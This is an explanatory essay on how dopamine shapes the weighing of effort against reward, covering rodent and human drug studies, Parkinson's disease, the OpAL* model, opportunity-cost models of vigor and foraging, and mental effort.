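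Blocking one type of dopamine receptor was enough to produce the shift. Ecopipam, which blocks D1 receptors, reduced pressing and increased chow intake at 0.1 and 0.2 mg/kg. Eticlopride, which blocks D2 receptors, also reduced pressing but did not reduce chow intake. Randall, Pardo and colleagues (2012) reported in *Dopaminergic Modulation of Effort-Related Choice Behavior* that 0.1 mg/kg of haloperidol, another D2 blocker, had the same effect in an earlier experiment with 32 rats. Feeding rats beforehand reduces their chow intake, but haloperidol did not, so the drug was not just reducing their appetite.

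The rats' enjoyment of food also seems to survive. Salamone and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats could press for a strong sugar solution or drink a weaker one for free. Tetrabenazine made them choose the weaker solution more often, but it didn't change which solution they preferred when both were free, or their facial reactions to the taste of sugar.

The rats were also still able to press. In another of the 2014 experiments, 0.75 mg/kg of tetrabenazine cut presses from 1,961 to 410 in the four most active rats. When these rats also received 2 mg/kg of MSX-3, they pressed 1,588 times. MSX-3 blocks a receptor for adenosine, a chemical that counteracts dopamine in the striatum. The antidepressant bupropion, which keeps dopamine active for longer, also reversed the effect of tetrabenazine.

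### Useful and wasted work when dopamine is high

Amphetamine increases dopamine, though it also affects other chemical messengers. Its effect on work depends on the dose. In *Pharmacological characterisation of the effort for reward task*, mice completed more trials for food after 0.3 mg/kg, but took longer to start after 1 mg/kg. When dopamine is already at a normal level, the drug sometimes has no effect. In *Refining the study of decision-making in animals*, animals had to rear up to touch a target on a screen. Amphetamine alone did not change how often they chose the harder response, but when haloperidol had made them choose it less often, amphetamine reversed the drop.

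Genetic changes avoid some of the side effects of drugs. After nerve cells release dopamine, a protein called the dopamine transporter carries it back in. Mice with less of this protein have more dopamine outside their cells and work harder for food. They don't learn about rewards any better than normal mice, so better learning can't explain their extra work. Adding D2 receptors to the accumbens also makes mice more willing to work, according to Soder, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Dose-response effects of d-amphetamine on effort-based decision-making and reinforcement learning*.

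In most of these tasks, an animal that does more work gets more of the food it prefers. But in an experiment by Beeler and colleagues (2010), mice with less dopamine transporter worked harder than normal mice for the same amount of food. The mice earned all their food by pressing two levers. One lever required more presses for food than the other, and the requirements changed often. The mice with less transporter noticed these changes as quickly as normal mice did, but they still pressed the more demanding lever more often.

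Amphetamine can also make rats waste effort. In some experiments, rats earn food only if they wait a set time between lever presses, and pressing too early restarts the wait. Under a ten-second rule, a rat that presses every 12 seconds earns five pellets a minute, while one that presses every 8 seconds presses 50% more often but earns nothing. D'Amour-Horvat and Leyton (2014) reviewed many such experiments in *Impulsive actions and choices in laboratory animals and humans*. Amphetamine usually made rats press too early, and in several studies it also reduced the food they earned. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced early presses.

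So high dopamine makes an animal do more without making it better at finding worthwhile work. Doing more helps in a task that rewards every additional response and hurts in one that rewards restraint.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The competing explanations are easier to compare if we add a weight on reward, w, to the simple formula:

value = w × reward − k × effort

Salamone and colleagues argue that dopamine makes animals less sensitive to the effort work requires (a lower k). *Putting desire on a budget* presents this view alongside the main alternative, that dopamine makes the prospect of reward more attractive (a higher w). A third group of theories, concerned with pace, treats tonic dopamine as a signal of the average reward rate, with a higher rate making it more worthwhile to hurry.

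Most of the experiments so far can't distinguish a lower k from a higher w, for the same reason that the maze controls can't rule out a loss of appetite. A rat climbs for two extra pellets when 2w is greater than k, so which arm is better depends only on the ratio of w to k.

Choices in which every option takes the same work are more informative. Lowering k should not affect them, while raising w should make an animal pick the larger reward more reliably or gamble for a bigger one. The maze without a barrier offers such a choice, and low dopamine did not change the rats' choices there. This is weak evidence that dopamine affects k rather than w, because a rat that nearly always picks four pellets over two would probably still do so if both seemed somewhat less attractive.

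Gambling gives a more sensitive test. *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who took levodopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, accepted more gambles when they stood to gain money but not when they stood to lose it. Since neither choice involved hard work, a weaker aversion to effort can't explain the change. But Frank also cites experiments in which drugs acting on cells with D2 receptors changed how strongly animals avoided effort without changing how sensitive they were to reward. Dopamine therefore probably affects how much weight both reward and effort get in a decision.

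The pace theories predict faster action in general. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes such an effect in people, who responded faster when rewards had recently been plentiful. Levodopa strengthened this tendency. But pace alone doesn't explain why rats on tetrabenazine eat more chow while pressing less. It also doesn't easily explain an experiment by Yttri and Dudman (2016), who stimulated striatal cells with D1 receptors whenever an animal had just moved slowly. The animals became slower, as if the stimulation had rewarded moving slowly. If these cells simply sped movement up, the animals should have become faster.

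#### What dopamine recordings show

*What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* (Walton and Bouret, 2019) reviewed recordings that seemed to conflict and found that they mostly agree: dopamine activity mainly reflects the reward to come and is less sensitive to the effort needed to get it. If dopamine determined how much effort counts against a reward, one might expect dopamine cells to respond strongly to how much work lies ahead. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues, 2026) still lists the reward account as an alternative to the older view that dopamine mainly mobilizes effort.

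The recordings fit a change in w best, but they don't rule out a change in k. Even if a dopamine burst depends only on expected reward, it could still quiet the cells that hold an animal back from hard work.

Dopamine also rises gradually as an animal gets closer to a goal, and the rise depends on how much reward the animal has earned recently. Frank suggests that this rise changes how the animal weighs reward against effort along the way. If he is right, an animal could have more reason to quit near the start of a task than near the end, even if every step takes the same work.

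### Stimulants and the button-pressing task

Soder and colleagues gave 30 healthy adults a placebo, 10 mg of amphetamine and 20 mg of amphetamine on different days, and had them do the EEfRT after each. The 20 mg dose made people choose the hard task more often. The drug also made some of them press faster, but the effect on choices remained when the researchers accounted for pressing speed. Amphetamine had no significant effect on a separate test of learning from rewards.

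The increase was largest when the hard task offered a low or middling expected reward. The researchers' formula helps to explain why:

value = reward × probability^h − k × effort

Here h measures sensitivity to the odds. *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance* (Hahn, Molla and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula and set effort to 1 for the hard task and 0.3 for the easy one. Suppose h is 1 and the hard task pays $3 against $1 for the easy one. At 50% odds, the hard task is the better choice if k is below about 1.4. At 88% odds, that threshold rises to 2.5, so most people choose the hard task even without the drug. A fall in k can change only choices that were already close.

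When Soder and colleagues fitted the formula to each person's choices, k fell as the dose rose, while h did not change significantly. The fall in k is consistent with the lower-cost account, but it could also reflect a greater weight on reward, because the formula has no separate term for that weight and any change in it would appear in k. If amphetamine doubled w and left effort costs unchanged, the fitted k would still fall by half.

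The same model includes a number for how consistently people choose the better option, which can help distinguish a higher w from a lower k. A higher w increases the effect of every difference in reward, so it should raise both that number and the frequency of hard choices. A lower k should not change the number. Soder and colleagues found only a weak trend toward more consistent choices, which slightly favors lower effort costs as the explanation.

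Hahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 adults and 20 mg of methamphetamine, and consistency again did not change. People chose the hard task more often on the drug, especially those who had rarely chosen it before. k fell in that group but not in people who were already hard-working, although they also chose the hard task slightly more often. The drug also made people feel good, but those who felt most euphoric were no more likely to work harder (r = 0.007), so the extra effort was apparently not a side effect of a better mood.

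### Parkinson's patients on and off medication

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and many patients take drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it. Researchers can therefore compare the same person's choices at two levels of dopamine. In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease* (2015), Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues tested 26 patients once on their usual medication and once after a night without it. In each trial, patients saw a tree with 1 to 15 imaginary apples and decided whether to squeeze a handle for them. The required force ranged from 60% to 110% of each person's maximum.

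The force at which a patient would accept half of the offers averaged about 89% of maximum off medication and 93% on it. The patients' maximum grip hardly changed, at 354 newtons off medication and 360 on it, and those whose movement symptoms improved most did not show the biggest change in their choices. Since patients decided before they squeezed, easier movement probably does not explain the result.

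However, the acceptance point doesn't show whether w or k changed. A person is indifferent when w × reward equals k × effort, so the acceptance point again depends only on the ratio of w to k. Patients on medication did less work than the 26 healthy people in the comparison group for one apple, but more work for nine or more. A change in the ratio alone can't explain this, because it would move every acceptance point in the same direction. The disease may make small rewards less motivating in a way that medication doesn't reverse, while medication makes large rewards more motivating.

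*Moving, fast and slow* describes an experiment on apathy that supports this reading. Le Heron and colleagues offered patients different sums of money for squeezing at different strengths. Apathetic patients turned down more of the low-reward offers, whereas medication made patients accept more offers that combined high reward with high effort. If apathy were just a shortage of dopamine, medication should have mainly affected the low-reward offers that apathetic patients refused.

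In *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, 37 patients could squeeze a handgrip to earn money for themselves or for a stranger. Medication increased their willingness to work for the stranger relative to working for themselves. A squeeze is equally tiring whoever gets the money, so if medication only made effort less off-putting, it wouldn't obviously have this effect. It still might if patients were already doing nearly as much as they ever would for themselves, because their effort for the stranger would then have more room to increase.

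### Mental effort

People also try to avoid thinking hard, and methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, makes them more willing to do it. In *Dopamine promotes cognitive effort by biasing the benefits versus costs*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between easier and harder mental work for different amounts of money. The researchers had also measured how much dopamine each person's striatum could make. Participants took a placebo, methylphenidate and sulpiride on separate occasions.

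People whose brains made more dopamine were more willing to do the harder work. The two drugs affected people who made less dopamine the most. According to an account of the study from Radboudumc (2020), the Dutch medical center, people with lower dopamine paid more attention to how hard the work was, and those with higher dopamine were more sensitive to the money. The researchers also tracked where people looked and found that information seen early influenced their decision more. Methylphenidate strengthened the influence of benefits in particular.

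Sulpiride did not make people lazier, even though it blocks D2 receptors. Some D2 receptors sit on the dopamine cells themselves, where they reduce dopamine release. Periche-Tomas and colleagues think that sulpiride most likely blocked these receptors and so increased dopamine. Knowing that a drug blocks dopamine receptors is therefore not enough to predict its effect on motivation.

Animal experiments on mental effort have given a different answer. Drugs that block dopamine receptors made rats avoid physical work but did not make them avoid a task that demanded more attention. Periche-Tomas and colleagues suspect that the tasks explain this result. Physical work depends heavily on dopamine in the accumbens, while mental work may depend more on the prefrontal cortex and the ACC. Rodent tasks also may not capture a deliberate decision about whether to think hard.

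More mental effort doesn't always produce better thinking, either. PsyPost's *So called smart drugs increase cognitive effort but decrease its quality* reports an experiment in which healthy people chose items to maximize their total value. On stimulants, they spent longer and made more moves but reached a lower total value, just as the rats that pressed too early did more work for less reward.

### OpAL\*, a model with separate weights for benefits and costs

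If dopamine changes both w and k, a good theory should explain how. OpAL (Opponent Actor Learning) is based on the two main groups of output cells in the striatum. Dopamine excites cells with D1 receptors, which promote actions, and inhibits cells with D2 receptors, which hold actions back. For each action, the model learns a number G, carried by the D1 cells, for its benefits and a number N, carried by the D2 cells, for its costs. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, extended the model to OpAL\*, in which the agent also adjusts its own dopamine level.

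The value of an action is:

action value = β(1 + ρ) × G − β(1 − ρ) × N

The symbol ρ stands for the state of the dopamine system at the moment of choice. When ρ is zero, benefits and costs count equally. When it is positive, benefits count for more and costs for less, and when it is negative the reverse is true. The number β controls how consistently the agent picks the action with the highest value.

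Suppose a rat has learned that climbing the barrier has a G of 4 and an N of 2, while the easy arm has a G of 2 and an N of 0.5. Let β be 1. With ρ at zero, climbing is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and the easy arm is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the rat should climb. Now let a drug lower ρ to −0.2. Benefits are multiplied by 0.8 and costs by 1.2:

- climbing: 0.8 × 4 − 1.2 × 2 = 0.8
- easy arm: 0.8 × 2 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.0

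The rat should now take the easy arm, although G and N have not changed. It still remembers where the four pellets are and has learned nothing new about the barrier. In this example, its preference switches at a ρ of about −0.14. If β is 5, the rat climbs the barrier on about 92% of trials before the drug and 27% afterward.

The same numbers reproduce the results of the control tests. If the easy arm is empty, its G is zero and its value is −0.6, so even on the drug the rat climbs the barrier to reach the other arm, which is worth 0.8. If both arms have a barrier, the two-pellet arm is worth −0.8, and the rat still prefers the four pellets.

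In the simple formula, lowering ρ to −0.2 multiplies w by 0.8 and k by 1.2, which raises the ratio of k to w by half. OpAL\* therefore combines the lower-cost and higher-benefit accounts. It also explains why a D1 blocker and a D2 blocker can have such similar effects on rats, since the first reduces the influence of the benefits of climbing and the second prevents dopamine from reducing the influence of the costs.

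#### How G and N are learned

After each choice, the agent compares the reward it got with the reward it expected. The difference is the prediction error, δ. With a learning rate α, the two numbers change like this:

- new G = G + α × G × δ
- new N = N − α × N × δ

Each change is proportional to the number's current size, so the changes compound. Suppose G and N both start at 1 and α is 0.1. After two pleasant surprises with a δ of 1, G has grown to 1.21 and N has shrunk to 0.81. Repeated disappointments shrink G and increase N.

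Over time, this makes G good at separating the best options and N good at separating the worst. For example, G differs more between actions rewarded 90% and 80% of the time than between actions rewarded 80% and 70% of the time. OpAL\* tracks how often rewards occur in the environment as a whole, and raises ρ when they are common and lowers it when they are scarce. This puts more weight on whichever number better separates the available options. In Jaskir and Frank's simulations, the model did better than several standard learning programs, especially when rewards were rare and there were many actions to choose from.

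The best evidence for the compounding rule comes from people. Frank reports that dopamine drugs make people better at choosing between options with high chances of reward, such as 80% and 70%, but worse at choosing between options with low chances, such as 30% and 20%. Low dopamine has the opposite effect. Part of the drug effect appears even when people take the drug only after learning, as the model predicts. A rival model that also has two opposing groups of cells, but uses a different learning rule, predicts the wrong pattern.

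The meaning of N is the weakest point of OpAL\* as a theory of effort. In the equations, N grows when an action yields less than expected. A tiring climb that always delivers four pellets wouldn't increase N unless the effort itself counted against the outcome, as the maze example assumes. Frank cites some support for this assumption, in evidence that animals need D2 cells to avoid physical effort, but most tests of OpAL\* involve uncertain rewards rather than hard work.

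### Apathy and compulsion

Apathy is common in Parkinson's disease. Estimates range from 17% to 70% of patients, depending on who was studied and how. Le Heron and colleagues think the true figure is about 30%. In more than a fifth of patients, apathy is among the first signs of the illness, appearing before years of disability could have caused it.

The evidence that dopamine loss explains patients' low motivation is mixed. Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe a study in which patients off medication squeezed less hard than healthy people, particularly for small rewards. Those who had lost the most dopamine fibers in one part of the striatum showed the largest drop. But brain scans have not consistently found fewer dopamine fibers in patients who report apathy, and motivation often stays low after dopamine treatment. Other chemical messengers, or damage to regions such as the ACC, probably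 contribute.

Some patients have the opposite problem. Dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, can bring on uncontrollable gambling, shopping, binge eating or sexual behavior. D'Amour-Horvat and Leyton call the evidence that the drugs cause these problems compelling. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one such disorder in 17.1% of those taking an agonist, compared with 6.9% of those who were not. Across all patients, 5.7% shopped compulsively and 5.0% had a gambling problem. A few patients spend hours on a repetitive, purposeless activity, such as sorting objects or taking devices apart, which neurologists call punding.

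OpAL\* offers a plausible explanation of the gambling. When ρ is too high, possible wins count for much more than the memory of past losses. Dopamine drugs can also interfere with learning, because a loss normally causes a brief dip in dopamine, and a drug that keeps stimulating the receptors may hide the dip. The gambler would then care less about losses and learn less from them. Punding is harder to explain, since sorting the same objects for hours brings no obvious benefit for the drug to magnify. More than four out of five patients on agonists in the survey had none of the disorders it covered, so a high dose of dopamine stimulation alone is not enough to make someone unable to stop.

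## How does the value of time affect working speed and quitting?

An animal whose time becomes more valuable should work faster and leave each task sooner. Two mathematical models lead to this conclusion, one about how quickly to press a lever and the other about when to leave a berry bush. In both, the value of time is the average reward rate, which is the reward an animal earns per unit of time in its environment. The pace theories of dopamine grew out of the lever-pressing model.

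### The best speed for an action

Most models of learning treat behavior as a series of choices between actions, such as turning left or right, and leave out how fast the animal performs them. In *Tonic dopamine* (Niv, Daw and colleagues, 2006), a simulated rat chooses both an action and a latency, which is the time the action will take. A short latency means high vigor.

A latency of t seconds has two costs. The effort cost is C/t, where C sets how tiring it is to hurry, so halving the latency doubles the effort cost. The opportunity cost is R × t, where R is the average reward rate. The rat can't do anything else during an action, so for each second the action takes, it forgoes the reward it earns in an average second.

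total cost = C/t + R × t

As t gets longer, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out. The slope of the total is −C/t² + R, and setting it to zero gives t² = C/R, so:

best latency = √(C/R)

Let C be 4 and R be 1. The best latency is 2 seconds, where the effort cost and the opportunity cost are each 2, for a total of 4. A latency of 1 second or 4 seconds would bring the total to 5. If the environment becomes richer and R rises to 4, the best latency falls to 1 second, with a total cost of 8. A rat that kept its latency at 2 seconds would have a total cost of 10.

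So when R quadruples, the rat should act twice as fast, and its effort cost per second rises from 1 to 4. Under the formula, the effort cost per second always equals R at the best latency, so a rat in a richer place should work harder during every second of work.

Raising C has the opposite effect on speed. If C rises to 16 while R stays at 4, the best latency rises back to 2 seconds. Niv and colleagues also include a fixed cost for each action, which is the same however slowly the rat performs it. The fixed cost affects whether the rat acts, but it drops out of the slope, so it has no direct effect on speed.

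R also depends on the rat's own behavior, because it is the rat's total earnings minus its total costs, all divided by the total time. Niv and colleagues therefore solved for R and the best behavior together. The square-root formula is exact when food depends only on the number of presses. When food depends partly on how much time has passed, the calculation is more complicated, but a higher R still makes faster action better.

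The same R applies to everything the rat does in a given setting, which explains why hungry rats do almost everything faster, including pressing a lever for water. If food is available in the same place, hunger makes it worth more. That raises R, so the rat gives up more reward for each second it spends on anything else, and it should do even its grooming quickly. A simple comparison of effort and reward wouldn't predict faster pressing for water, because hunger doesn't make water more valuable.

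### Does tonic dopamine carry the average reward rate?

Niv and colleagues proposed that tonic dopamine, probably in the nucleus accumbens, signals R to the rest of the brain. Part of their argument is that if bursts and dips of dopamine signal how far rewards differ from expectations, their average over a long period should equal R, the average reward rate. Dopamine that built up slowly from many bursts would then give a running estimate of R. Niv and colleagues doubt that this slow build-up is the whole mechanism, because an animal that has just become hungry needs to speed up before it has earned any of the food it now values more.

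To imitate dopamine loss, they gave the simulated rats a signal of only 40% of the true R. By the square-root formula, each action should then take about 58% longer. The simulated rats pressed less, and the drop was larger when each pellet required many presses, as it is in real rats with depleted dopamine. When one press earned a pellet, the simulated rats spent most of the session eating, so slower pressing hardly changed the total. The difference between schedules therefore arose without any added aversion to long stretches of work. The model predicts that dopamine loss slows individual presses even on the easiest schedules, which a count of total presses could miss.

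The model also makes an unusual prediction about the barrier maze. On the first trial after losing dopamine, a rat should still climb for the four pellets, but more slowly. It should switch to the easy arm only after a few trials, as weaker dopamine bursts lower the value it has learned for the larger reward. Rats with depleted dopamine do take longer to reach the food when they choose the barrier arm. But slowness alone is poor evidence about R, because cutting R by 60% lengthens the best latency exactly as much as multiplying C by 2.5.

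The slowness of patients with Parkinson's disease is ambiguous in the same way. According to *Computational Modeling of Parkinson’s Disease Across Scales*, a 2026 review, patients move as if they underestimated the opportunity cost of time, while related models attribute their slowness to a higher perceived effort cost.

More direct evidence comes from changing the reward rate and dopamine separately. In one experiment, people picked out the odd item in a display for money, and levodopa strengthened the link between recent rewards and faster responses. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* argues that this result shows a causal effect of dopamine.

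Recordings from rats at the University of Michigan support one part of the proposal and challenge another. A rat started each trial by poking its nose into a lit hole, then chose left or right for a chance at a sugar pellet. The odds on each side were 10%, 50% or 90% and changed without warning. Rats started trials sooner when more of their last ten had earned a pellet. The researchers sampled fluid from the accumbens every minute and measured 19 chemicals. Dopamine followed the reward rate far more closely than any of the others, although the reward rate explained only about 15% of its variation. Once the researchers accounted for reward, dopamine did not depend on how many trials the rat attempted, so it was not just a by-product of activity.

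Faster measurements showed that dopamine also changed from second to second. It climbed as the rat got closer to a possible pellet and jumped when a click signaled that one was coming. These changes matched the value of the upcoming reward better than they matched prediction errors. Higher dopamine over a minute could therefore reflect more time spent close to rewards, without requiring a separate slow signal.

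The researchers then used light to make dopamine cells fire for half a second. When they did this at the start of a trial, rats that had wandered off began sooner, with the typical delay falling from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds. The extra dopamine made them more likely to set off, but they didn't run to the hole any faster. The model has only one latency, so it can't represent these two effects separately. When the stimulation came just after a choice, the rats were more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial.

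Berke's *What does dopamine mean?* argues that results like these challenge the usual view that slow (tonic) changes in dopamine affect motivation and fast (phasic) changes drive learning. Dopamine can promote movement in less than a second, so the cells that receive it need some way other than timing to distinguish a signal for action from a signal for learning.

The human experiment in *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) is a more serious problem for the theory. Healthy people did two tasks that required force. In one, pushing harder finished the task sooner. In the other, the duration was fixed and pushing harder earned more money. If dopamine signals the value of time, levodopa should have increased force mainly in the first task, but it did so only in the second. This fits a change in how people weigh reward against effort much better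 than a change in R.

Mikhael, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, point out that the average-reward theory explains only some of the findings on tonic dopamine, and that a rival theory, in which dopamine controls how precisely the brain represents information, explains others. They try to save the average-reward theory by combining the two, and propose that a higher average reward makes precision more worthwhile.

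Dopamine tends to rise with the reward rate, and changing dopamine levels affects vigor. The evidence that dopamine affects vigor by signaling the value of time is much weaker. The square-root formula does not depend on dopamine having this role, since an animal could track R in some other way.

### When to leave a depleting patch

Researchers can also study R by looking at when animals leave a patch of food. An animal picking berries from a bush finds fewer and fewer, and at some point it should move to the next bush. Ecologist Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem states that an animal should leave a depleting patch when the rate at which it finds food there falls to the average rate for the whole environment, counting travel time between patches.

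Suppose every bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2. The table shows the average rate for a forager that always spends the same time at each bush:

| Minutes at each bush | Berries from each bush | Berries per minute with a 3-minute walk | Berries per minute with a 1-minute walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 24 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 28 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
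| 5 | 30 | 3.75 | 5.0 |

With a three-minute walk between bushes, the best possible average is 4 berries a minute. The fourth minute at a bush yields 4, so the forager gains nothing by staying for it and can leave after three minutes. With a one-minute walk, the best average rises to 6. The third minute at a bush yields only 6, so the forager can leave after two. The bushes are the same in both cases, but the shorter walk makes time spent elsewhere more valuable.

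If picking and walking are equally tiring, effort lowers the current yield and the average yield by the same amount, so it doesn't change the best time to leave. Leaving times can therefore be used to measure how an animal values its time separately from effort, which slow movements can't.

### People in rich and poor environments

In *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, Le Heron, Kolling and colleagues (2020) based a farming game on the theorem. Players held down a key to collect milk from a field of cows and watched a bucket fill more and more slowly. When they released the key, they had to wait six seconds before reaching the next field. On the rich farm, half the fields were high-yield and a fifth were low-yield. The poor farm had the reverse proportions. A colored border told players which farm they were on, and they spent about ten minutes on each.

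The 39 young adults in the first experiment behaved roughly as the theorem predicts, although nobody had told them the best strategy. They stayed longer in better fields, and they left fields on the rich farm 3.6 seconds sooner than fields on the poor one. When they left, the bucket was filling faster on the rich farm than on the poor one, by almost exactly the ideal amount.

But players stayed too long everywhere, by eight seconds on average. Overstaying lowers a player's earnings, which makes the environment poorer for that player and justifies leaving a little later. Le Heron and colleagues calculated that this accounts for only about a second and a half of the delay. Animals overstay too. One proposed reason is that traveling in nature can expose them to predators, and another is that they may have things to do besides eating. In a commentary on the experiment, Marzecová and colleagues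 also suggest preferences about time and random variation in behavior.

In the second experiment, 29 people aged 60 to 78 played once on a placebo and once on cabergoline, a drug that stimulates D2 dopamine receptors. On cabergoline, they left the poor farm's fields 1.2 seconds sooner and the rich farm's 0.3 seconds sooner, which reduced the difference in leaving times between the farms (p = 0.023). The drug did not significantly change how much they adjusted to the yield of the field in front of them.

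Le Heron and colleagues conclude that the drug made the poor farm seem richer. That is a reasonable reading, but neither of those two changes was statistically significant alone. A signal that simply raised R should also have affected the rich farm, though the researchers suggest that the signal may already have been near its ceiling there.

Constantino and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in Parkinson's patients with a different foraging task. Patients off their medication stayed longer in each patch and left at a lower yield, as they should if they underestimated what they could earn elsewhere. Low dopamine usually makes people and animals do less, but it made these patients keep going with what they were already doing.

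Niv and colleagues' model has a version of the same effect. When R is low, simulated rats act slowly and spend little effort on speed, so the fixed penalty for switching to another action matters more by comparison and they switch less often. Le Heron and colleagues suggest that apathy might work this way too. If someone chronically underestimates the rewards available elsewhere, switching never seems worthwhile, even from sitting in a chair. This would mean that a very passive person can also be very persistent, but they have not tested the idea.

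Mice may not calculate an average rate. Bukwich, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Integration of Time and Reward Explains Value-Sensitive Foraging Decisions*, found that mice in a virtual foraging task departed from the theorem in ways that a simpler mechanism could explain. In this mechanism, passing time pushes a mouse toward leaving, rewards push it toward staying, and a slowly changing level of patience scales the whole process. The mechanism can approximate the theorem but isn't equivalent to it, so an animal can leave sooner because its patience has changed, even if its prospects elsewhere have not.

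### Mental effort as a signal of what else the mind could do

Thinking hard feels like work, even though it has no obvious equivalent of climbing a barrier. *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) explains this feeling as a signal of opportunity cost. The mental processes needed for a demanding task can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them for arithmetic means not using them for something else. In this model, the brain compares the costs and benefits of continuing, and the person feels the result as effort, which pushes them to ease off. The paper offers this as an alternative to the view that mental work uses up a limited physical resource.

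According to *Feeling the force*, which tested mental effort over a simulated workday, the most readily available alternative to working is daydreaming. A harder memory task leaves less room for daydreaming, so it has a higher opportunity cost. If the reward for finishing is fixed, each extra hour makes the work less worthwhile, and the model predicts that people will withdraw effort even though they could continue.

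Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, connect this idea with the average reward rate, R. Say a habitual response takes one second and earns 5, while thinking takes three seconds and earns 8. Thinking earns 3 more but takes two more seconds, so it is worthwhile only if R is below 1.5 per second. After subtracting the value of the time used, thinking is worth 8 − 3 = 5 and habit 5 − 1 = 4 when R is 1. When R is 2, thinking is worth 2 and habit 3. A person in a richer environment should therefore rely more on habit.

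Usually nobody knows these numbers in advance. Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain roughly estimates the benefit from how much better the best available outcome is than a typical one. If careful and careless choices turn out about the same, there is little reason to be careful. They also note that comparing this benefit with R is shortsighted, because it ignores effort that brings benefits only later, such as training an employee who is currently doing badly.

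#### Why long projects are not unbearable

Long-term goals are a problem for the opportunity-cost account of effort. Someone writing a doctoral thesis gives up years of other activities and could almost always be doing something more enjoyable. If effort is the feeling of opportunity cost, writing a thesis should feel unbearable.

One reply is that the feeling concerns only the next stretch of work. The brain compares an hour of writing with the best other use of that hour, not with everything the thesis will ever displace. An hour that brings the thesis noticeably closer to completion can easily be worth more than the alternative.

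But then it's unclear why the hour should feel like effort. Kurzban and colleagues themselves ask why revising a manuscript is unpleasant when it serves important goals. A commentary published with their article says they give no clear answer and proposes that the cause is monotony, since experienced scientists have revised many manuscripts. Another possible answer is that the brain gives too little weight to distant benefits, so a future degree hardly counts compared with daydreaming now. That would explain the discomfort, but it would also make the feeling a biased guide, and someone who always obeyed it would abandon projects worth finishing.

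A high opportunity cost may be a result of boredom rather than its cause. A person who hates chess would rather do almost anything else during a game, but perhaps only because chess is boring. In that case, the boredom needs its own explanation. *When do we experience effort?*, a 2026 paper, also rejects cost-based accounts of the feeling of effort, although it acknowledges that they cover mental and physical effort in the same way.

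#### Testing whether a richer environment reduces mental effort

Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, tested the idea with several kinds of mental task, including perceptual judgments and switching between rules. When people's recent reward rate was high, they responded faster and made more mistakes. Otto and Daw interpret this as people withdrawing mental effort because their time had become more valuable. The same pattern would appear if people were simply in a hurry, but in this theory the two explanations are closely related, since careful thought takes time.

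*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* describes research predicting the opposite, that people try to control their feelings and behavior when rewards are plentiful and stop trying when rewards are scarce. Both patterns could occur. Plentiful rewards may lead people to believe that effort is worthwhile, which raises the benefit of control, but they also raise the value of the time that control takes. Experimenters would need to vary the benefit of control and the value of time separately to find out which matters more in a given task.

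Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2022), in *The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs*, give a more specific account of what a tired or bored person could be doing instead. They propose that fatigue reflects the value of pausing to process information internally, which would improve later decisions, and that boredom reflects the value of exploring the outside world. Pausing and exploring both give up some reward now to do better later, so this theory covers a kind of investment that a simple comparison with R leaves out.

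It also offers an answer to the chess question. When a player stops learning from a game, exploration becomes relatively more valuable, and the player experiences that difference in value as boredom. Someone still learning from the game could have the same alternatives and feel no urge to leave.

### Raising the price of time or the price of effort

The latency formula also shows how a higher opportunity cost affects an entire job. Suppose the job consists of 100 actions and C is 4 for each. At an R of 1, each action takes 2 seconds, so the job takes 200 seconds and has a total effort cost of 200. At an R of 4, the job takes half as long, 100 seconds, but its effort cost doubles to 400.

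The agent also becomes choosier at the higher R, because the lowest achievable cost of each action, including time, rises from 4 to 8. It should therefore drop an action that earns 6, which is worth doing only at the lower R.

Raising C from 4 to 16 while R stays at 1 also brings the cost of each action to 8, so the agent drops the same work. Any work it keeps now takes 4 seconds per action instead of 2. Both changes make an agent give up low-value tasks, but a higher effort cost slows the rest of its work and a higher opportunity cost speeds it up.

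An agent can also be wrong about R. Suppose the berry picker with the three-minute walk believes it could average 7 berries a minute, when the best it can do is 4. It leaves each bush after two minutes, because the third minute would yield only 6 berries. That is a minute too early, but the picker never stops looking for berries. In an hour it visits 12 bushes instead of 10, walks for 36 minutes instead of 30, and collects 216 berries instead of 240.

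## Are effort costs fixed, or does experience change them?

An animal can misjudge how hard a task will be, but experience can correct its learned estimate within a few attempts. It is harder to establish whether experience also changes how much animals and people mind a given amount of work. Rewarding people for effort has made them choose slightly harder tasks, but the main experiments tested them only minutes after the training.

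### Learning how much work a task will take

The primary cost signal arrives during the work, as a rat's muscles strain and the seconds pass. The rat can then compare it with what it expected and adjust its estimate by a fraction, α, of the difference:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (actual cost − old estimate)

Suppose climbing the barrier for four pellets normally has a cost of 1, and the rat's estimate is correct. The rat then hurts its leg, which raises the cost to 3. If α is 0.4, the estimate rises to 1.8 after one climb and 2.28 after two. The two easy pellets are the better choice once the estimate passes 2, so the rat stops climbing.

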